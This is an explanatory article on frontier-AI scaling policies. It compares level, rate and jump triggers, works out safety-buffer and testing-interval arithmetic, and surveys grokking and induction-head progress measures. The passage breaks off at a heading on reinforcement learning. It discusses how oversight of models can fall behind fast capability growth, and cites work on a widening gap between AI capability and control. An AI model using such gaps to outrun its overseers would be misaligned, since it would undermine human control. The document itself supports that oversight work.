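# Safety triggers based on how fast AI capabilities grow

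## What it means to act on speed instead of level

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, publish safety rules for themselves. Most of these rules are level triggers, meaning that when tests show a model can do something dangerous, the company must add protections before going further. A few are rate triggers, which require action when capability rises faster than a stated pace, regardless of its level at the time.

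Until recently, the distinction mostly concerned specialists. Then, on 5 November 2026, AP (2026) reported that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. The estimate came from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a research group that tests frontier models and reviews developers' safety claims. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), that it had met a speed threshold in its own safety policy. It based this judgment on what it expected of future models.

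### Scaling policies and level triggers

A scaling policy is a developer's published commitments on what it tests and what safeguards it adds as its models grow more capable. Anthropic issued the first in September 2023. By the end of 2025 twelve companies had one, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found capability thresholds in nine of them. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original Anthropic policy matched each capability level with required protections, and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place before the next level. The 2025 wording of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allows the company to deploy a model only if its capabilities are far enough below the threshold or the stronger safeguards are already running.

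OpenAI's cybersecurity rule is a useful example because it was triggered in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. A model at the High level needs strong safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, Critical means that a model can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level for Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI tightened security, paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new requirements, and monitored every use of the model as an agent. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026)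 concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, and disclosed that the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release in the meantime. Two days later, OpenAI released the model with the added protections that its *Safety overview* (2026) describes.

That rule did not depend on how long the climb took. OpenAI deployed the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity in February, only six months before the August alarm. If the climb had taken six years, the rule would have triggered at the same point and imposed the same requirements, but the company would have had far longer to prepare.

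### What there is to measure

Measuring how fast a capability grows requires a way to score the capability and a scale to measure its growth against. Training a language model begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a very large collection of documents. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the fragment that came next, so lower is better. Pretraining is usually followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, which they can test separately.

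A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. Benchmarks are the usual evidence for a level trigger, but they are poorly suited to measuring speed. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, so a better model could not score any higher. Percentages distort speed even below that ceiling. Suppose a model's underlying ability grows steadily and its chance of solving a typical task follows the usual S-shaped (logistic) curve. The score p then rises at a rate proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a score of 50% and 0.09 at a score of 10%. The score therefore climbs almost three times as fast in the middle of the test as near the bottom, even though ability is growing at the same pace.

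A capability index reduces this problem by estimating a single score for each model from its results on many benchmarks of varying difficulty. The research group Epoch AI publishes one, and Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR estimated Anthropic's pace using the company's internal version of that index.

Effective compute measures capability indirectly, through the inputs to training. It is the amount of computation used in training multiplied by improvements in algorithms, so a method that gets the same result from a third of the computation counts as a threefold gain. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the measure to explain what "double the rate of progress" means. If computation and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold. Double the rate means two years of progress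 in one, so effective compute grows 9 × 9 = 81-fold, not 18-fold. Because the gains multiply, speed here is the slope of the logarithm of effective compute over time.

### Three clocks

Capability can rise quickly by one measure of time and slowly by another. Within a single training run, time is measured in training steps, and developers track progress by testing successive checkpoints. Grokking, a sudden rise in performance on unseen examples long after a model has memorised its training examples, happens on this timescale. Outsiders rarely see this progress because developers seldom share checkpoints.

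Researchers can measure how fast capabilities grow with compute or over time. To measure growth with compute, they train small and large models in the same way and plot what each can do. An ability that seems absent in the smaller models and appears abruptly in the larger ones is called emergent. Anyone with access to the released models can measure growth over time by comparing successive frontier models.

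The compute clock and the calendar are linked. Write C for capability, F for effective compute and t for time:

dC/dt = (dC/d log F) × (d log F/dt)

The speed of capability growth over calendar time equals the capability gained from each increase in effective compute, multiplied by how fast effective compute grows. Suppose every tenfold increase adds 10 points to a capability index. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, the index rises by about 9.5 points a year; if it grows 81-fold, the index rises by about 19. Yearly growth doubles even though each tenfold increase still adds 10 points. A rate trigger therefore has to specify whether it measures growth against calendar time, effective compute or progress through a training run. Calendar time matters most for preparation, since engineers, regulators and hospitals work in weeks and months. Progress through a training run matters for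 dangers inside the company, where a model may acquire a capability midway through a run, before anyone has planned its release.

### Three rules

With C as measured capability, the possible rules are short.

- **Level:** C > c∗
- **Rate:** dC/dt > r∗
- **Jump:** C − Ĉ > kσ

The level rule fires when capability passes a fixed value c∗, and the rate rule fires when capability rises faster than a fixed speed r∗. The jump rule fires when a score exceeds Ĉ, the score predicted from the earlier trend, by more than kσ, where σ is the standard deviation of past forecasting errors and k is a chosen multiple. If k = 3 and the errors follow a bell curve, chance alone would set off the jump rule about once in 740 tests.

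Developers who have adopted rate rules define r∗ relative to an earlier pace. Anthropic's threshold is double the earlier rate. OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves AI is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common procedure for such rules, which is to quantify progress, establish a baseline trend, and then check whether a new model breaks that trend.

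The choice of scale for C partly determines when the rate rule fires, because a steady rise on one scale can be an accelerating rise on another, as the benchmark percentages above showed. The level rule, by contrast, still fires at the same model after any rescaling that keeps the models in the same order, as long as c∗ is converted to the new scale.

In an invented example comparing the rules, an index has been rising by 1 point a month, and forecasts assume it will continue at that rate. The developer tests monthly and sets a level threshold of c∗ = 120 and a rate threshold of r∗ = 2 points a month. With σ = 2 and k = 3, the jump rule triggers when a score is more than kσ = 6 points above forecast. Two models rise from 100 to 124, one gaining 1 point a month for two years and the other gaining 12 points a month for two months.

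| Rule | Two-year climb | Two-month climb |
|---|---|---|
| Level: above 120 | Month 21, at 121 | Month 2, at 124 |
| Rate: above 2 points a month | Never | Month 1, at 12 points a month |
| Jump: more than 6 points above forecast | Never | Month 1, at 112 against a forecast of 101 |

On the slow path, only the level rule fires, and the developer has had about twenty months to anticipate it. On the fast path, the rate and jump rules fire a month before the level rule, with the model at 112. The effective warning is shorter than a month, because at 12 points a month the model gains the remaining eight points in twenty days. If the safeguards need three months to build, an early alarm helps only if the developer then stops or slows capability growth. A rate trigger that only requires a report would change little here.

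### A jump is not an acceleration

The fast path in the table is too short to show whether it is a jump or an acceleration. A jump is a much larger gain over a short stretch of training, compute or time than the earlier trend predicted. An acceleration is a lasting increase in the trend's slope.

Suppose a model gains 9 points on the same index in the first month and 1 point a month after that. The jump rule fires at once because the score is 8 points above forecast, and the score stays 8 points above the old trend line. People lose eight months of preparation time, and that loss stays fixed. Now suppose instead that the slope rises to 2.5 points a month and stays there. The excess over forecast grows by 1.5 points a month, so the jump rule doesn't fire until month 5. The index is 18 points ahead of the old trend line after one year and 36 after two, and every further gain takes less time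 than it would have at the old rate.

A single result above the trend is consistent with both explanations. Waiting for more results and averaging them helps, but whether the rate rule is triggered can depend on the averaging period. The one-off jump averages 2.3 points a month over six months, which triggers the rule, but 1.7 over twelve months, which does not.

Real trends raise the same doubt. METR estimates each model's time horizon, meaning how long humans take on tasks that the model completes about half the time. According to the essay *METR Time Horizons*, time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and have grown about tenfold a year since, so the doubling time fell from roughly seven months to under four. But the essay predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on compute. If so, the faster growth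 came from quickly scaling up a new method from a small base, and a rate trigger would have responded to a real but temporary speedup.

### The basic case for and against

The argument for watching speed starts from the time left to prepare. If the slope holds, a model at C reaches c∗ after

T = (c∗ − C)/(dC/dt)

A level reading gives only the numerator of that fraction. When the index above is at 112, T is eight months at the old pace and twenty days at the fast one, but a level trigger responds the same way in both cases. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* cites economic models in which automated AI research compresses many years of progress at the current rate into months. In its framework, OpenAI justifies its own speed threshold in much the same way, saying that new capabilities and risks could appear faster than its existing oversight could identify and reduce them.

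Another reason to act on speed is that a level threshold can be set in the wrong place. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's argument did not account for the possibility that AI research could accelerate substantially before AI fully automates it. A company that waits for full automation could pass through the dangerous period before reaching its own threshold. Cotra adds that a speed-up may compound, since faster research yields better AI researchers; her naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. That figure assumes the compounding continues, which nobody has yet observed for long.

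Speed already influences decisions without any formula. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said that rapid progress in its internal research, a security incident and the early Astra results made stronger safeguards urgent. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and held back its largest planned run. OpenAI presented this as its own judgement and cited no speed threshold.

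However, the rate rule never fired for the slow model in the left-hand column of the table, even though that model reached 124, the same score as the fast one. A model's usefulness to someone attacking a power grid does not depend on how long the developer took to build it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) therefore argues that security measures should be based mainly on demonstrated capabilities and should take into account the remaining real-world barriers to misuse.

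Fast growth can also be harmless. A model that climbs from 20 to 44 in two months breaks the same speed limit as the one that climbs from 100 to 124, and ends up 76 points short of the threshold. What matters is whether protections keep up. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses this as a gap G between the capability of AI and the capability to control it, so that

dG/dt = dC_AI/dt − dC_control/dt

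The gap widens whenever AI improves faster than control does. According to the paper, this follows from the notation and is not evidence that it is happening, and whether safeguards still suffice depends partly on the margin they started with. A developer with a wide margin can stay safe through a year when the gap widens quickly, while a developer with no margin is at risk even if it widens slowly.

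A speed threshold is harder to set than a level threshold. Alaga and Schuett found even levels hard in *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 proposal for developers to halt together when a model fails a danger test. They argue that pausing is so intrusive that the threshold should be high, but that a high threshold risks missing dangerous models. Unlike a speed, a level can at least be tied to a specific harm, such as a novice making a known pathogen, which suggests which safeguard to add. Anterola and colleagues accept this difference, basing their thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons on expected harm and using the rate of progress only for automated AI research, which they do not tie to any one route to harm.

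These objections are strong if a rate trigger replaces the level trigger, but much weaker if a developer uses both, because a slow climb to a dangerous level would still set off the level trigger. Speed also matters for a level trigger, because a developer knows C only on the days when it tests. In the example, the fast model went from 8 points below the threshold to 4 points above it between consecutive monthly tests.

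## Testing intervals and safety buffers

A level trigger works only if capability grows slowly enough. Developers test at intervals and safeguards take time to build, so the trigger has to be set below the level considered dangerous. The gap between the two is the safety buffer. Anyone who sets a buffer and a testing schedule is also assuming a maximum speed of growth, usually without stating it.

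### The buffer condition

Suppose a rule fires at capability c∗ and the danger begins at c∗ + b, where b is the buffer. Capability grows at rate r, the developer tests once every T, and safeguards take P to prepare. In the worst case a model passes c∗ the day after a test. The next test finds it at c∗ + rT. If development carries on while engineers prepare the safeguards, capability stands at c∗ + r(T + P) when they finish. The warning is long enough only if

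r(T + P) < b

Suppose a capability index rises 14 points a year, and the developer tests every six months (T) and needs three months to prepare safeguards (P). The buffer must then be more than 14 × 0.75 = 10.5 points. If growth doubles to 28 points a year, it must be more than 21. A level trigger with buffer b therefore leaves enough time to prepare only if the growth rate r stays below b/(T + P). For a 10.5-point buffer on this schedule, that limit is 14 points a year.

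| Growth per year | Buffer needed | Buffer needed if development halts at the alarm | Longest gap between tests with a 10.5-point buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 points | 10.5 points | 7 points | 6 months |
| 28 points | 21 points | 14 points | 1.5 months |
| 42 points | 31.5 points | 21 points | No gap is short enough |

More frequent tests shorten T but not P. If capability grows twice as fast and the buffer stays the same, the developer in this example has to test four times as often. At 42 points a year, capability crosses the buffer during the three months of preparation, so even continuous testing would not give enough warning. Halting development at the alarm removes P from the condition, which then becomes rT < b.

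If a developer's models have never overrun its safety buffer, that is weak evidence that the buffer is wide enough. Models pass the trigger level at arbitrary points between tests, on average halfway through the interval. If scores rise 14 points a year and tests are annual, a 7-point buffer would be enough about half the time, so a developer could go through several model generations before one overran it.

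Three months is also optimistic for some safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal system for finding jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards, that would match everything the participants in its public bug bounty could find. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company finished in October, ahead of schedule, after seven and a half months. With that value for P, the buffer in the example grows from 10.5 points to almost 16. Security against state-backed thieves takes even longer. In the first version of its scaling policy, Anthropic (2023) guessed that a later tier of models would need "multiple years of advance planning". Two years of preparation would require a 35-point buffer. A trigger set that low would fire on models that are nowhere near dangerous, so work on the slowest safeguards has to start from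 a forecast, before test results show a need for them.

### Spacing tests by compute

If a developer tests after every fixed multiple of effective compute, the testing schedule speeds up along with development. Let k be the multiple between tests, g the factor by which effective compute grows in a year, and B the buffer, also expressed as a multiple. With P in years, the condition becomes

k × g^P < B

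Taking logarithms gives the earlier formula with the constant log k in place of rT. Faster growth therefore no longer increases the capability gained between tests, but it still increases the capability gained during P, because P is measured in calendar time.

Anthropic's 2023 policy called for testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute (k = 4), including partway through a training run, and aimed to give warning while a model was still a factor of six short of the danger (B = 6). At the ninefold yearly growth in Anthropic's own later illustration, three months of preparation would require a buffer of 4 × 9^0.25, or 6.9, which is more than the policy's six. If growth were twice as fast, at ninefold every six months or 81-fold a year, the required buffer would be 12.

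The policy's commitment to pause avoided this problem, because P drops out of the calculation once training stops. The remaining factor of 1.5 allowed training to continue while staff ran the tests. It corresponds to about 67 days of growth at the ninefold rate and 34 days at the doubled rate.

A short deadline can work nearly as well as an immediate pause. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for smaller developers, also spaces full tests at fourfold increases in compute, and has the developer halt if it cannot confirm adequate security within four weeks of starting them. A sixfold buffer is large enough for this rule at both growth rates, since growth from the start of one test to the deadline for the next is a factor of 4.7 at the ninefold rate and 5.6 at the doubled rate.

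These calculations require knowing how far away the danger is. The 2023 policy based its buffer on task scores. A model reached the warning level for autonomy if it passed half of a set of tasks, with one success in ten attempts counting as a pass. That standard is cautious, but it doesn't establish that a model would need six times as much compute to become dangerous. In its policy change log, Anthropic (2026) reviewed the policy's first year in October 2024 and acknowledged that the tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its techniques could not predict buffers with confidence. It judged the risk minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale.

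### What policies require

Anthropic was one of several developers that tied tests to compute. The beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2023) called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for a test at every sixfold increase. The Korean company Naver instead ties retesting to a multiple of performance, according to METR's survey of safety policies. The survey also covers the Code of Practice for the EU's AI Act, which leaves each developer to define its own trigger points.

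| Policy | Interval first set | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Every 4× in effective compute, and every 3 months | Replaced by public risk reports every 3–6 months, with extra analyses for significantly more capable or riskier models |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Every 2× in effective compute, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough | Replaced by tests of each frontier release and of updates with unexpectedly large gains |
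| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Every 6× in effective compute, and every 3 months of fine-tuning progress | Replaced by an assessment at first release and after any material gain |
| Naver, 2024 | Every 3 months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold | No replacement in METR's December 2025 survey |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Trigger points based on, for example, time, training compute or inference compute | Stands, with an updated report at least every 6 months for a developer's most capable models |

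Naver's sixfold multiple is hard to apply literally because a benchmark score above 17% cannot rise that much. The framework suggests using the amount of computing as an indicator.

Anthropic dropped its intervals in stages. It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline and said the delay had improved them. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work, but kept the fourfold compute rule. Critics disagreed about how binding the new interval was. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that the company had promised only to check "routinely" whether a full assessment was due, while a commenter interpreted the same text as guaranteeing one at least every six months. The February 2026 rewrite removed the compute rule. Under the July 2026 text, Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining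 that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analyzed. The 30 days start when the company makes that determination, which may be well after the model acquired the capability.

In April 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explained that advances in reasoning allowed the company to improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that testing had to keep up. OpenAI (2026) says the framework still governs its practice. The framework's clause on updates with "unexpectedly significant" gains is an early form of jump rule, but it sets no numerical threshold for how far gains must exceed expectations.

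The three American developers no longer use any of the compute multiples they set. They now rely on calendar deadlines and judgments about whether a model is much better than the last. A six-month deadline allows effective compute to increase threefold if it grows ninefold a year, and ninefold if it grows 81-fold a year. The ninefold increase alone would exceed the old sixfold buffer. The judgment clauses may trigger testing earlier, but only if staff notice the gain and call it significant. Anthropic's current policy also commits it to delay development only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over competitors. In other circumstances a pause is optional, so the condition must include P again.

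### Gains that compute misses

Developers had good reason to stop relying on compute alone, because a model can become more capable after training. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls such improvements non-model gains and sorts them by source. Inference gain comes from using more computation when the model runs, such as for longer reasoning or many parallel attempts. Systems gain comes from what people build around the model, especially scaffolding, the software that gives it tools and organizes its work. Asset gain comes from restricted resources that the developer never had, such as classified data or specialized hardware.

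Their examples show that these gains can require little training compute. With a technique that combines many reasoning attempts, a small open model, Qwen3-4B, performed about as well as OpenAI's larger o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text. Google's Big Sleep, a language model connected to a code browser and a debugger, became the first such agent to find a previously unknown software flaw, and outside groups have since built comparable systems. Specialized data can help even more. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which it gave the same improvement as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute would have. A gain of that size in a dangerous field would far exceed a sixfold buffer.

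Improvements in post-training, the stage of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after pretraining, cause a related problem. Goemans and colleagues count standard post-training as part of the model, and effective compute should in principle include it. But Anthropic proposed tracking effective compute through measures such as pretraining loss, which can miss a better way of training a model to use tools. By 2025 the company was counting these gains in months because it had no metric for their effect, according to a passage quoted in METR's survey.

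For a released model, the buffer has to cover these additions as well:

r(T + P) + e < b

Here e is the most that users can add to the model's score before the developer retests it and responds. In the worked example, a scaffold that adds three points raises the required buffer from 10.5 to 13.5, even if the developer trains nothing new. A developer can reduce e by testing with the best available scaffolds and plenty of computation. The 2023 policy took a similar approach, counting a model as dangerous if enhancements costing less than 1% of its training cost could make it so.

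One objection is that the base model still limits what any scaffold can achieve, and most of the striking demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues accept much of this, but reply that non-model gains let more people reach a dangerous level of capability, even if the highest level stays the same. They recommend watching public leaderboards and code repositories for new techniques, and retesting released models whenever one appears. That should work reasonably well for published scaffolds, but it will not reveal what a government can do with its own classified data. And if anyone can download a model's weights, the developer can't withdraw the model when a retest gives a bad result.

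### Faster tests, wider buffers or a rate trigger

More frequent testing is the first remedy to try because it adds no restrictions on models that pass, though it can't shorten the time it takes to build safeguards. Anthropic's missed deadline shows that there is a limit to how often developers can test carefully, since drawing out what a model can do takes time and a rushed test can make the model look weaker than it is. Developers can run quick automated tests far more often and reserve slower expert work for models that show a clear gain. OpenAI describes a similar combination, and the EU Code allows lighter tests at its trigger points.

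A wider buffer covers both delays, but it means acting on weaker models. With growth of 28 points a year, a 21-point buffer gives the same nine months that a 10.5-point buffer gave at 14 points a year. If growth then falls back to 14, the developer has protected a model that is eighteen months short of dangerous. Companies will be tempted to trim a buffer that wide. The 2023 policy even provided for this. If an alarm turned out to have come from a buffer wider than sixfold, staff were to construct new tests before training resumed.

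A rate trigger gives no extra time by itself. It is most useful for checking the assumption behind the level trigger, which suggests setting it at r∗ = b/(T + P), the speed at which the existing buffer stops being enough. In the example, that is 14 points a year. A threshold at double the earlier pace, the form Anthropic uses for acceleration caused by AI research, would not be crossed until growth reached 28 points a year, when the buffer would be half the necessary size. Crossing r∗ should oblige the developer to test more often, widen the buffer or slow down. Once growth is so fast that preparation alone would use up the buffer, testing more often is no longer enough.

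Slowing down has recently become a practical option. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a general halt to AI development but argues for going slowly enough to navigate it safely. Anthropic, which he heads, has postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has also paused general release of new advanced models so that safeguards can keep up. In the condition, postponing training lowers r, at least for a while. Holding back a release keeps e small by denying outsiders the model, but capability inside the company can keep growing as fast as before.

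These calculations hold only if growth is steady. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. With a 10.5-point buffer, an 11-point jump can take a model from just below the trigger to past the danger level between two tests. A rate trigger calculated from earlier results would give no warning, and only a test during the training run could catch the jump in time.

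## Sudden gains within a single training run

A test partway through a training run catches a jump in capability only if the test takes place after the jump and before the danger. Researchers have therefore looked for progress measures, which are quantities that change smoothly during training, even while test scores are still flat. Most of the evidence comes from small models trained on artificial tasks, because researchers can repeat those runs hundreds of times. Most work on models with billions of parameters dates from 2025 and 2026.

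The value of such a signal to a developer depends on how long before the jump it appears, how much compute it takes to measure, whether anyone could have chosen it before seeing the jump, and whether it works on frontier models.

### What happens during grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported the best-known example of a jump. They gave a small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, part of a table of results and trained it to fill in the rest. One table held division modulo 97, arithmetic in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Trained on half of this table, the model got nearly all of that half right within 1,000 steps. It barely improved on the other half until about step 100,000, and it took close to a million steps to get nearly all of it right.

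The length of the delay depends heavily on the setup. On a different table, with 25–30% of the entries as training data, removing one percentage point of the data made the median time to generalize 40–50% longer. Removing five points at that rate would make the delay five to eight times as long. With much more data, the training and test scores rose together, with no delay. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced grokking on images and language and eliminated it on arithmetic. A developer therefore can't assume that a delay measured under one training recipe will hold under another.

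Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what changes inside the model during the plateau. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and then reverse-engineered the finished network. It had learned to treat numbers as angles. For inputs a and b, it scores each possible answer c with waves of the form

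cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where k sets the frequency. The wave reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. At a single frequency some wrong answers score as high as 0.998, so the network adds together waves at five frequencies, which all peak together only at the correct answer.

Training went through three phases, measured in epochs, or passes through the training data:

1. **Memorization, up to epoch 1,400.** The network learns the training pairs individually. Its training error falls, but it still fails on new pairs.
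2. **Circuit formation, up to epoch 9,400.** The wave method gradually takes shape in the weights, while scores on both training and test pairs stay flat. The likely cause is weight decay, a training setting that constantly pulls the weights toward zero and so favors a compact general method over thousands of memorized answers.
3. **Cleanup, up to epoch 14,000.** Weight decay strips out the memorized answers, and performance on new pairs suddenly improves.

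By the time a test shows the ability, then, the network has already built most of the machinery for it.

### Computing a progress measure

Nanda and colleagues tracked the hidden phase with two measures. Both start from the scores the network gives every possible answer for each of the 12,769 pairs. A Fourier transform splits those scores into waves of different frequencies.

To compute restricted loss, the researchers keep only the constant term and the 20 wave components belonging to the five key frequencies, then measure the error. This shows how well the general method would do without interference from memorized answers. To compute excluded loss, they delete the key components instead and measure the error on the training pairs, which shows how well memorization would do by itself. Excluded loss began to rise around epoch 1,400, about 8,000 epochs before the visible jump began, as the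 network came to rely less on memorization.

However, nobody could have used that notice at the time, because the calculation requires the five key frequencies, which the researchers read off the finished network. Nanda and colleagues also acknowledged that they could not predict when the jump would come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that researchers usually understand the final mechanism first and then look for it in earlier checkpoints. A developer could reuse such a measure when training a similar model, but not when a capability appears for the first time.

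Other researchers have looked for signals that don't require knowing the mechanism. The simplest candidate is the overall size of the weights, but *ILDR* (2026), which proposes a different detector, notes that this size usually shifts at or after the jump. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) measures spectral entropy, which is how evenly a model's internal activity is spread across different directions. Spectral entropy falls before grokking, and checking it takes about 8 milliseconds, adding less than 0.05% to training time. But it can also collapse in a network that never generalizes. Part of the computation also grows with the cube of the network's width. Going from the experiment's width of 128 to 16,384 would multiply that part by about two million, so a large developer would have to use an approximation.

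Several of these signals have failed outside the setting where researchers found them. The detector in *Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in* (2026) gave 79 to 154 epochs of warning in all 20 grokking runs of one experiment, but failed when the network used a more common type of artificial neuron. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) found a signal that seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. In a retest with the criteria fixed in advance, it also fired on runs that never generalized. The signal had mostly been detecting a change the experimenter had made to the training.

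### Forecasting induction heads

Howe had more success with induction heads, which let a model continue a repeated pattern. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues described their abrupt appearance in language models in 2022. If a text has mentioned Ada Lovelace once, a model with an induction head can predict "Lovelace" the next time it reaches "Ada". A previous-token head first labels each word with the word before it, and the induction head then finds the word labeled "Ada" and copies it. Since the induction head depends on the previous-token head, the previous-token head is a natural warning sign for it.

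In public checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open language models, the previous-token score rose before the induction score. After about 1.1 billion tokens of training text, the previous-token score had reached 0.37, while the induction score was 0.019. At the next checkpoint, at about 2.1 billion tokens, the induction score was 0.93.

To test whether the first component could predict the second, Howe trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random starting points. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The previous-token alarm triggered a median of 975 steps earlier, and it ranked the runs almost exactly in the order that induction appeared. A rule based on training loss ranked them equally well, but it triggered only 50 steps before induction appeared, so it was detecting the jump as it happened.

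Howe then fixed the rule and applied it to new runs. The predicted interval contained the jump in all ten runs of a wider model and in nine of ten runs on a different artificial language. The rule still had a weakness, because halving the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update, more than doubled the gap between alarm and jump. What stayed roughly constant over 80 runs was the proportion:

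t_jump ≈ 1.19 × t_alarm

The alarm came about 84% of the way from the start of training to the jump. In a final blind test, an interval based on this ratio contained the jump in all five runs.

Nobody knows whether the ratio would hold for a frontier model or for another capability. If it did, the alarm for an ability that emerges on day 60 of a run would go off around day 51. That would leave about nine days, which is long enough to pause training but much shorter than the three months it took to build safeguards in the earlier worked example.

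The alarm can also fire when induction isn't developing. Howe built a language in which previous-token heads were useful for a different reason, and the alarm fired in all ten runs where induction could not develop. Requiring an early rise in copying behavior as well eliminated those false alarms. Howe needed runs with induction deliberately blocked to discover this, and dozens of normal runs to calibrate the rule, whereas a frontier developer typically trains each model once. For most dangerous capabilities, researchers also don't know of any component that has to form first.

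### Other abrupt changes

On the sparse parity task, a model's test score can stay flat while it learns. The input is a string of random bits, and the answer is whether a few hidden positions contain an odd or even number of ones. Using all but one of those positions is no better than guessing, because the last bit can still make the total odd or even. Barak, Edelman and colleagues proved in 2022 that training strengthens the right mechanism while accuracy is flat, and Nanda and colleagues took the idea of a progress measure from this work.

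Researchers can use the local learning coefficient, usually written λ, to track changes in the geometry of the loss. Nearby weight settings whose loss is within a small amount ε of the current model's loss form a region, and its volume shrinks roughly as ε^λ as ε gets smaller. If ε becomes 100 times smaller, the volume falls 100-fold when λ is 1 and a million-fold when λ is 3. A low λ means that many weights can change without hurting performance, which suggests a simpler solution. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues used the coefficient in 2024 to divide the training of small transformers into stages. Their method identifies the stages after the fact, and estimating λ requires perturbing the weights and recomputing the loss many times for each checkpoint.

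Researchers often call these changes phase transitions, by analogy with water freezing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that before using the term, researchers should identify a quantity that tracks the mechanism, rather than rely on a sudden bend in one training curve. They should then test whether the change in that quantity becomes sharper or more stable as they vary the data, the model's width or the amount of compute.

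### Grokking in language-model pretraining

Language models usually see each document about once in pretraining, whereas the arithmetic models went over the same examples thousands of times. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) looked for grokking under these conditions in ten checkpoints of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The model learned different groups of documents at different times, and scores on related test questions rose later, with no single jump across the whole model. The delay was longer for math and code than for commonsense questions.

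OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text through only a few of its subnetworks. Li and colleagues measured how similar these routes were for different documents and how smoothly each route ran from one layer to the next. After the model had learned a group of documents, the routes became more similar and smoother, even though training loss had leveled off. In all four subject areas, both measures correlated with test scores at 0.92 or higher in absolute value, while the correlations for training loss were erratic. The measures take almost no extra computation because the model computes the routes anyway.

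These correlations provide little evidence about early warning. Li and colleagues calculated them from checkpoints saved after test scores had begun a sustained rise, and any two quantities that trend steadily over a handful of checkpoints will be strongly correlated. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) also object that Li and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it, so pretraining may not explain the whole pattern, and that they defined grokking through training loss, without a held-out set for comparison.

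Muckatira and colleagues built such a comparison for grammar. They trained models with 35 to 130 million parameters and tested them on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. They separated the pairs whose key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text from those whose phrase had not. On five grammatical patterns, the models reached 80% accuracy on the familiar phrases before the unfamiliar ones. Random splits of the pairs into groups of the same sizes rarely produced such a gap.

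A developer could compute this gap for any ability with enough test questions. High scores on familiar wording and low scores on new wording would suggest that a general ability might follow. But the study included only patterns that the models eventually learned, so its results don't show how often this warning would be wrong. Searching a frontier model's full training text for matching phrases would also be a much larger job.

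### Jumps in reinforcement learning

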